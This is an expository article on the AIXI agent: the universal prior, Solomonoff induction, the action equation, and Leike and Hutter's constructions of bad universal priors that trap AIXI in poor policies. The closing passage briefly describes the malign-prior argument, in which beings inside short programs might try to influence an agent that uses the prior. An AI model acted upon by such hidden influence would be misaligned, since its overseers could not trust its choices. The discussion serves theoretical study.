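# AIXI's assumptions: the universal prior, deterministic action choice and the reinforcement-learning setting

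## How AIXI is defined and what it assumes

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, proposed it in 2000 and developed it in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). A textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt followed in 2024. AIXI combines two older theories. It uses Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, which gives a rule for predicting any sequence of data that a computer program could have produced, to assign probabilities to the consequences of its actions. It then uses sequential decision theory to choose actions based on those probabilities.

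No computer can run AIXI, because the probabilities it uses are incomputable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that unlimited computing power would not by itself solve artificial intelligence. It would make perfect chess trivial, since a machine could search every possible game to its end, but driving a car would not be trivial, because nobody has written down precisely what problem the driver has to solve. AIXI is a proposed way to state such problems exactly. It is still used as a theoretical limit; *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the best-understood formal account of machine intelligence at its upper end.

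### Actions, percepts and value

The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

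A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ to each action after every history. It is deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action. An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ to each next percept, given the history and the latest action. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history.

Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, also assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. AIXI's setting does not require this, so a door may stay locked because of a button pressed a thousand steps earlier. There is also no guarantee that the agent can recover from a mistake.

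The agent's goal is to collect reward over time. An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, so the theory multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. A common choice is $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

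$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k .$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever each reward lies in that range. The value also obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \frac{\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_t e_t)}{\Gamma_t}.$$

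The current value is the average, over the next action and percept, of the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Replacing the average over actions in this recursion with a maximum gives the optimal value $V^*_\nu$, the highest that any policy can reach in $\nu$. Leike notes that a policy attaining this value exists if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights are summable.

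An agent that knew the true environment, usually written $\mu$, could follow the optimal policy for $\mu$. Hutter calls this informed agent AI$\mu$ and considers it unremarkable, since knowing $\mu$ removes the hard part. AIXI replaces $\mu$ with a universal belief $\xi$, and its name is AI$\xi$ spelled out.

### Solomonoff induction

The belief $\xi$ is easiest to understand without actions. The task is then to watch a sequence of symbols and predict the next one. Solomonoff's method uses a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. The particular machine that a theorist picks, and on which program lengths therefore depend, is the reference machine. Suppose that its input is a stream of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's probability for a string $x$ is the chance that the output then begins with $x$:

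$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs, which have no bits left over once $x$ has appeared. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability that $\ell(p)$ coin flips produce $p$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

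The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near one million, because hardly any such records can be described much more briefly. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant. No program computes $K$ exactly, but it can be approximated from above by finding shorter and shorter programs that print $x$.

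The shortest program for $x$ contributes one term of the sum, so $M(x) \geq 2^{-K(x)}$. Simple strings therefore have high prior probability, in the spirit of Ockham's razor. Every other program that fits the data also keeps some weight, following Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations consistent with the evidence.

To predict, one divides: $M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = M(x_{1:t}) / M(x_{<t})$, where $x_{1:t}$ means the first $t$ symbols and $x_{<t}$ those before the $t$-th. How well does this work? Take a sequence that some program prints in full, such as the binary digits of $\pi$. Hutter derives the following bound on the total error:

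$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\leq\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \ln M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln M(x_{1:\infty}) \;\leq\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(x_{1:\infty}).$$

The left side sums, over all time, the squared difference between 1 and the probability that $M$ gave to the symbol that actually came. The first inequality holds because $(1-a)^2 \leq -\frac{1}{2}\ln a$ for $0 < a \leq 1$. The equality holds because the step-by-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The last step uses $M \geq 2^{-K}$ again. Since the sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so $M$ eventually predicts the sequence with near certainty.

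For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most about 347. Leike also states that someone who always bets on the most probable symbol under $M$ makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program, which here means fewer than 1,400 in an infinite sequence. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur. Leike adds that the probability $M$ assigns to the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

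Random sources obey a similar law. Let a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generate the data. For binary sequences, the expected total of the squared differences between $M$'s predictions and $\mu$'s is at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$, up to an additive constant. Solomonoff proved this in 1978. Hutter extended it from predictions to decisions that carry a loss between 0 and 1 each. If $L$ is the expected total loss of a predictor that knows $\mu$, then a predictor that uses $M$ loses at most

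$$2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

more. Suppose that $\mu$ has a complexity of 1,000 bits and that even the informed predictor expects 100,000 errors in a million guesses, because the source is noisy. The predictor that starts from no knowledge of $\mu$ then expects at most about 18,000 further errors, less than 2 per cent of the guesses.

$M$ is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution, because the probabilities of the continuations of $x$ can sum to less than $M(x)$. The shortfall comes from programs that print $x$ and then nothing more. $M$ is also lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below, but without a guaranteed bound on the error. The program runs all possible programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to its estimate of $M(x)$ each time it finds a program $p$ that prints $x$.

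### Environments that take actions as input

An agent's percepts depend on its actions, so AIXI needs a version of $M$ that takes actions as input. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. In each cycle, the agent's machine writes an action on one tape. The environment's machine reads the action and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent's machine then reads. Each machine also has a private work tape.

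The notation $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ stands for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs that have no probabilities of their own. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call such a function a chronological semimeasure if the probabilities of the possible next percepts never add up to more than the probability of the percepts so far, whatever action $a_t$ the agent takes:

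$$\sum_{e_t} \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\leq\; \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

"Chronological" means that a percept may depend on past actions but never on future ones. Using an inequality instead of an equality again allows for environments that stop responding. The class has to include them because there is no way to filter out the programs that fail to compute proper probabilities, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

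AIXI's belief about percepts is a weighted average of all lower semicomputable environments of this kind, the universal mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)} .$$

$K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's number in a fixed list of all such environments. The weights $w(\nu)$ are the universal prior. The same formula works for any countable class of environments and any positive weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI in that general form, as the optimal policy in the mixture.

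The universal mixture has a second form, which sums over programs:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t}) = e_{1:t}*} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

Here $q$ ranges over programs that read the actions one at a time and print percepts. These programs are deterministic, but they can represent the random environments allowed in the first form because part of a program can serve as a supply of coin flips. Consider an environment that gives reward 1 with probability 3/4 at each step and otherwise gives 0. A program can imitate it by reading two of its own unused bits per step and outputting reward 1 unless both are 0. If the instructions take $c$ bits, four programs of length $c + 2$ cover the first step, one for each setting of the two extra bits. Three of the four output reward 1, and their combined weight is $3 \cdot 2^{-(c+2)}$, or $\frac{3}{4} \cdot 2^{-c}$, the weight of the instructions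 times the probability of the reward. The sum over deterministic programs therefore contains the random environment, with weight $2^{-c}$. This holds in general because, as Leike explains, every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some deterministic machine that receives fair coin flips.

Wyeth and Hutter state that the two forms agree up to a constant factor, meaning that each is at least some fixed positive multiple of the other. This is enough for the convergence results, but the two versions may still choose different actions when the options are close in value. "AIXI" therefore refers to a family of agents, one for each combination of reference machine and tie-breaking rule.

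As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})} .$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. In the program form, the update removes every program whose output contradicts the history and leaves the rest unchanged. Since actions are only inputs, the agent's choice of action is never evidence about which environment it faces.

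### The action equation

For an agent that plans up to a final step $m$, Hutter's definition fits on one line. After history $h_{<t}$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_t + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}*} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal mixture in its program form, applied to the sequence of actions and percepts from step 1 to step $m$. That sequence includes the actual past, so the sum excludes programs that contradict the history without a separate updating step. Obtaining probabilities would require dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs. This total is the same for every action under consideration, so the division cannot change which action is best, and Hutter omits it.

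The bracket holds the reward that the agent would collect along this particular future. Each $\sum_{e}$ takes an expectation over the possible percepts at one step, weighted by the mixture. Each $\max_a$ selects the best action at one step. Because $\max_{a_{t+1}}$ stands to the right of $\sum_{e_t}$, the plan may choose a different action at step $t+1$ for each percept that could arrive at step $t$. The leftmost operator, $\arg\max$, returns the action that achieves the maximum instead of the maximum itself. Any rule can break ties between actions, and Hutter suggests taking the first in alphabetical order.

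The alternating maxima and sums describe a tree of possible futures. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps left, the tree has $4^{10}$ branches, a little over a million. A computer could search that tree but could not compute the weights on the branches exactly.

The version of the equation for an unlimited future multiplies each reward by its discount weight and lets $m$ grow without bound. Aslanides gives this version in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of AIXI and related agents.

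### A two-step example

Suppose that only two environments remain possible, two steps are left, and rewards are not discounted. Environment A has weight 1/4 and gives a reward of 1 for action 0. Environment B has weight 1/8 and gives a reward of 1 for action 1. In each environment, any other action gives a reward of 0. Dividing each weight by the total, 3/8, gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3.

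The first reward shows the agent which environment it is in, whichever action it takes. After action 0, a reward of 1 means the environment is A and a reward of 0 means it is B. After action 1, the reverse is true. In every case, the agent can get a reward of 1 at the second step.

| First action | Total reward if A is true (2/3) | Total reward if B is true (1/3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
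| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4/3 |

AIXI starts with action 0. The equation as printed omits the division by 3/8, so the comparison would be between 5/8 and 1/2, but the choice would be the same.

The example also shows why the order of sums and maxima matters. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect a total reward of at most 4/3, by taking action 0 twice. Choosing the second action after seeing the first percept raises this to 5/3, so the information in that percept adds 1/3. AIXI's equation already includes such gains. As Genewein and colleagues emphasise, AIXI therefore explores when it expects information to lead to more reward later, and it needs no separate bonus for novelty. In this example, both first actions reveal the truth equally well, so AIXI gives up no reward to learn it. When one action reveals nothing, or the informative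 one yields less reward, AIXI may rationally choose not to find out.

### What holds without further assumptions

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition: no policy has a higher value in the universal mixture. That value is itself an average over environments,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}),$$

so AIXI achieves the best possible average score across all environments in the class, with simple ones counting most. The claim is exact but modest. In 2003 Hutter offered "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Genewein and colleagues, with Hutter among the authors, put it more narrowly: other agents may collect more reward in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under this prior. A different prior would make a different policy Bayes-optimal, by the same definition.

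The second guarantee concerns learning. Let the true environment $\mu$ be any computable environment that assigns proper probabilities, and let the agent follow any policy $\pi$. Then, with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

The mixture's estimate of how much reward the policy will bring converges to the correct value. Leike proves this result, and Hutter's 2005 book has a weaker version in which the expected size of the error goes to zero. Because $\mu$ is one term of the mixture $\xi$, $\xi$ gives every history, however long, at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. A 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that when two distributions are related in this way, their forecasts of the entire future converge as data accumulate. The value is an expectation over that future, so the two values converge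 as well.

This is on-policy convergence, because it concerns only the histories that the agent's own actions produce. Suppose that action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and the agent only ever takes action 0. Its forecasts for action 0 become accurate, but it may keep expecting no reward from action 1, since no percept ever corrects that belief. Leike stresses that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows, and that this value can remain far below the optimum. Convergence to the optimum, $V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi}_{\mu} \to 0$, is a separate property called asymptotic optimality. Aslanides contrasts the two limits to show that AIXI has on-policy convergence but lacks asymptotic optimality. A predictor sees the correct symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the action it took, and Hutter acknowledged in 2003 that no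 acting agent can have a loss bound like Solomonoff's.

### The assumptions

Genewein and colleagues list a computable environment, Solomonoff's prior and a time horizon or discounting scheme as core assumptions. The other assumptions are built into the form of the definition and are easier to overlook. AIXI assumes the following.

- The agent's initial beliefs are the universal prior, in which environments with shorter programs usually weigh more. What counts as short depends on the reference machine.
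- The true environment belongs to the class of lower semicomputable environments. AIXI itself is incomputable and falls outside that class.
- The class includes semimeasures, so the universal mixture leaves some probability unassigned.
- The agent always takes an action of highest expected value, and it can do so without randomising.
- Reward reaches the agent as a number inside each percept, and the agent's only goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of those numbers.
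- The discount weights have a finite sum, or the agent plans only up to a fixed final step.
- The agent has a perfect memory and bases each choice on the complete history.
- The agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not believe that the game is computing the player.

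## The choice of reference machine behind the universal prior

The reference machine determines which environments count as simple. Solomonoff's theory works with any choice of machine, because changing it adds only a fixed amount to the bound on a predictor's mistakes. AIXI has no similar guarantee, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some reference machines make it follow a bad policy indefinitely, even though the resulting prior is still universal.

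### The invariance theorem

Any universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its input begins with the right instructions. Let $c$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes machine $U'$ behave like machine $U$. Such a program is an interpreter for $U$. Placing it in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ gives a program for $x$ on $U'$, so

$$K_{U'}(x) \leq K_U(x) + c .$$

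The invariance theorem states that switching from one universal machine $U$ to another, $U'$, lengthens the shortest program for a string $x$ by at most a constant $c$, which depends on the two machines but not on $x$. The proof adds a $c$-bit interpreter to the front of a program for $U$ so that $U'$ can run it. Doing the same to every program in Solomonoff's sum gives $M_{U'}(x) \geq 2^{-c} M_U(x)$.

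Solomonoff's error bounds are proportional to the complexity of the data, so a change of machine adds only a fixed amount to them, however long the sequence runs. If the new machine needs a 200-bit interpreter, the bound on the total squared error for a sequence with a 1,000-bit program rises from 347 to about 416, and the limit on wrong guesses rises by about 280.

The constant can still be large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the theorem is reassuring only if the two machines are fixed before the data arrive. The complexity per symbol then converges to the same value on both machines as the sequence grows. But a theorist who already has a particular sequence can find two machines on which its complexities differ by any amount. For example, one of them might print a million-digit record when given a very short program. Despite the theorem, for any two universal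 priors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. When a computable source generates the data, however, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1, whichever machine is used.

### Why acting is different

An agent's prior influences its actions and therefore the evidence it receives, so the agent may never see the evidence that would correct a poor prior.

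Suppose that action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 in two environments, G and H. In G, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. In H, taking action 1 even once makes the reward 0 forever. The expected reward per step from trying action 1 equals the prior probability of G, so the agent tries it only if that probability exceeds 1/2. If the probability is 0.6, the agent tries action 1 and learns which environment it is in. If it is 0.4, the agent takes action 0 forever, and because both environments then give the same reward, no percept ever changes that probability. If G is the true environment, the agent loses half of the available reward at every step. The two priors differ by a factor of 2.25 in the odds of G against H, which corresponds to little more than one bit of program length.

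Leike and Hutter's constructions enlarge this effect using a short lemma. Let $\xi$ be a universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights, let $\rho$ be any lower semicomputable environment, and let $q > 0$ and $q' \geq 0$ be rational numbers with $q + q' \leq 1$. Then $q\xi + q'\rho$ is also a universal mixture. Every environment keeps at least $q$ times its old weight, so none drops to zero. A theorist can therefore put almost all the prior weight on one chosen environment and still have a universal prior.

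### The indifference prior

The first construction applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, after which rewards no longer count. Let the actions be 0 and 1, and let $U$ be an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter define a new machine $U'$ that treats the first $m$ bits of its program as a mask $s_{1:m}$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \text{ xor } s_{1:t}) .$$

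Xor flips an action if the mask bit for that step is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. After step $m$ the mask is 0 and has no effect. Program $p$ runs as it would on $U$, except that it receives the masked actions.

Consider a lifetime of one step and a program $p$ that pays a reward for action 1. On $U'$, the program $0p$ pays for action 1, and the program $1p$ pays for action 0. Both are one bit longer than $p$ and have equal weight, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. For $m$ steps, the universal mixture of $U'$ is

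$$\xi'(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{s_{1:m}} \;\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m}\text{ xor }s_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}*} 2^{-m-\ell(p)} = \sum_{s_{1:m}} \;\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,s_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}*} 2^{-m-\ell(p)} .$$

The second equality holds because, as $s_{1:m}$ runs through all strings of $m$ bits, so does $a_{1:m} \text{ xor } s_{1:m}$. The right-hand side does not depend on the actions, so according to $\xi'$, nothing the agent does affects its percepts during its lifetime, and every policy is optimal. Experience does not help either, because each step has its own mask bit and past percepts carry no information about the next one. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends entirely on how it breaks ties. For more than two actions, the same proof works with modular addition in place of xor.

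Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and its design depends on the agent's lifetime. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer applies. They note a similar weakness in sequence prediction: if the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, Solomonoff's bound does not even guarantee fewer than $m$ mistakes in the first $m$ guesses.

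### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs no finite lifetime. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture while the agent follows $\pi$. From the first deviation onwards, $\nu$ returns observation 0 and reward 0 forever, a condition that Leike and Hutter call hell:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \begin{cases} \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) & \text{if all actions so far agree with } \pi,\\ \xi(e_{<k} \,\|\, a_{<k}) & \text{if the first deviation is at step } k \text{ and } e_k = \cdots = e_t = (0,0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

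The environment $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class because $\xi$ is lower semicomputable and $\pi$ is computable. By the lemma on mixtures, $\xi' = \frac{1}{2}\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$ is a universal mixture for any small computable $\varepsilon > 0$. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent with prior $\xi'$ keeps following $\pi$ as long as the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$.

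Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The prior weights are then 0.5 for $\nu$ and 0.05 for $\xi$. They add up to 0.55, which the theory allows, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of about 0.909 and 0.091. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components assign the same probability to every percept, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights where they started:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{0.5\,\nu(h)}{0.5\,\nu(h) + 0.05\,\xi(h)} = \frac{0.5}{0.55} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.909 .$$

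Even after a billion steps of experience, the agent estimates the same risk of hell as it did at the start. At each step it compares the following values.

| Next action | Value under $\nu$ (weight 0.909) | Value under $\xi$ (weight 0.091) | Value under $\xi'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one $\pi$ prescribes | above 0.1 | above 0.1 | above 0.1 |
| Any other | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

Even if deviating would bring the maximum reward forever under $\xi$, its value is at most $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.091. Conforming has a value above 0.1, so the agent never deviates to find out whether the threat is real.

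For example, suppose an agent faces two levers, one that always gives a reward of 0.2 and another that always gives 1. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always pulling the first. On-policy convergence brings the agent's estimate of $\pi$'s value to the correct 0.2. If the estimate never falls to 0.1 along the way, the agent pulls the first lever forever and collects a fifth of the available reward. A single pull of the other lever would give a reward of 1 and refute $\nu$.

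A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail at sequence prediction, the task for which Solomonoff built his theory. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior is built around a policy that gets only every third bit right, the agent earns an average of 1/3 per step, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this failure, because expected losses at later steps don't affect its choice.

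The threat cannot arise in an ergodic Markov decision process. There, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state, so permanent hell is impossible. In this class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best achievable value, provided the agent looks further and further ahead over time. AIXI's class, by contrast, includes environments with irreversible consequences.

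The original proof builds $\nu$ out of $\xi$, so it needs a class that contains its own mixture. Leike later removed this requirement. His proof gives each environment a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell otherwise, and it gives the partner much more weight. The problem therefore also affects Bayesian agents with smaller classes that contain these partners. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites bad universal priors as a reason for the failure of an earlier conjecture that AIXI always comes to act optimally in computable environments.

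### Legg-Hutter intelligence

These priors also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages a policy's value over all environments, using the universal prior as weights. In the version that Leike and Hutter analyse, the score is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi ,$$

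where the values are those at the start, before any action. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the measure use the same universal mixture. All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. No policy can reach either end, because the class contains an environment that always pays 0 and another that always pays 1.

When the agent and the measure use different mixtures, a suitable prior for the agent can bring AIXI's value as close as desired to that of any computable policy $\pi$, in every environment. Discounting makes rewards after some step $k$ almost worthless, and there are only finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps. A theorist can therefore choose $\varepsilon$ below the value of $\pi$ on all of these histories, and a dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps. If $\pi$ has a nearly minimal score, AIXI's score is nearly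 minimal too. With a finite lifetime, even an incomputable policy is optimal under some universal prior, because a finite table can store all the actions that matter.

The mixture can also be chosen so that the measure gives a particular agent a low score. Suppose that an ordinary version of AIXI begins with action 0. Let $\nu$ be an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is 0 and reward 1 forever otherwise, and let the measure use the mixture $0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi$. This version of AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99. Similarly, some universal mixture makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy.

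A score of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reference machine is specified. Leike and Hutter cite a convention proposed by Legg and Joel Veness, which is to choose a symmetric prior so that random behaviour scores exactly 1/2. This fixes a reference point on the scale, but Leike and Hutter do not think it solves the problem of choosing a machine.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whatever the reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not depend on the prior, because it does not weight the environments. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

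Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ were at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach, at a point where later rewards still count. We can construct an environment that first reproduces the percepts in $h'$, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ takes and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does strictly better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

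The new environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for classes of environments much smaller than AIXI's. A policy that always takes action 0 is Pareto optimal, and so is one that picks its actions arbitrarily.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine. This weakens Hutter's 2003 description of AIXI as the most intelligent "unbiased" agent, since an agent with a dogmatic prior satisfies the same definition.

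### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural and suggest that their results can guide the search for better ones. But the search needs a criterion that excludes the bad machines without simply listing them.

In 2010, Markus Müller proposed a way to rank universal machines objectively. He considered a random process that moves from one machine to another, with probabilities that depend on the length of the interpreter each move requires. If the process settled into a stationary distribution, in which each machine kept a constant share of the probability, that distribution could serve as the ranking. Machines that others can imitate with short interpreters would rank above those that require long ones. Müller found that no stationary distribution exists, so the process yields no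 such ranking.

A more modest criterion starts from a familiar machine $U$ and accepts another machine $U'$ only if each has a short interpreter for the other. This excludes the machine behind the indifference prior when the agent's lifetime $m$ is long, because that machine needs an $m$-bit interpreter to imitate $U$. For a lifetime of a million steps, the interpreter would be a million bits long.

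The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, its machine can imitate $U$ with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or four bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This matters little for prediction, since four bits add fewer than six mistakes to a predictor's error bound. For $U$ to imitate that machine, the interpreter must contain descriptions of $U$, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. A limit on the interpreter's length can therefore exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but a policy such as "always take action 0" needs only a few bits. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the criterion moves the arbitrary choice to $U$.

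Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can settle which reference machine to use. The theory justifies a universal prior on the grounds that it leads to correct predictions on all computable sources in the long run, but every universal prior does that. Any argument for a "most natural" machine must therefore appeal to something else, and in Sterkenburg's view it begins to look like an ordinary argument for assuming that the world has one kind of structure instead of another.

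Practical approximations do not avoid the choice of machine either. Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some machine and some finite limits on computation. Two such approximations need not converge to the same predictions, even on data from a computable source. Defenders who answer the incomputability objection by pointing to approximations can therefore no longer say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the limit.

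### Training as a remedy

Another response to a bad prior is to correct it with experience. A commenter under the LessWrong post *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* argues that there is no single correct prior to look for, and that development should instead begin with a phase of "pure learning", in which an operator overrides the agent and forces it to try various actions. The commenter expects all universal priors to converge if this phase is long enough.

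This works immediately against the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ if the threat is false. The operator forces one deviation from $\pi$, and the environment returns a positive reward. Since $\nu$ gave that percept probability 0, Bayes' rule removes $\nu$ and leaves only $\xi$.

There is also a general reason to expect training to help. On-policy convergence applies to any policy, including one that picks actions at random. Such a policy gives every sequence of, say, ten actions a positive probability, so if the agent's forecasts become accurate under it, they must become accurate for each of those sequences too.

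No fixed amount of training is enough for every reference machine, because Leike and Hutter's construction can easily be delayed. An environment $\nu_N$ can copy $\xi$ for the first $N$ steps, whatever the agent does, and punish deviations from $\pi$ only after that. The lemma on mixtures allows a universal prior with half its weight on $\nu_N$, and $N$ steps of training leave the relative weights of $\nu_N$ and $\xi$ unchanged. Forced actions are also dangerous when the environment really contains irreversible mistakes, so the operator has to know which actions are safe to try. Adding exploration to the agent's own policy carries the same danger.

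The outlook may be better for ordinary machines, but theorists have not yet shown this. Two open problems are whether a good curriculum can overcome the initial differences between machines, and when a short sequence of observations brings the beliefs based on two machines close together.

### The malign-prior argument

The dogmatic prior contains a threat because a theorist put it there. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that a similar threat might arise on ordinary reference machines without a theorist adding it, because short programs may contain intelligent beings who try to influence whoever uses the universal prior. LessWrong contributors have since debated this idea as the "malign prior".

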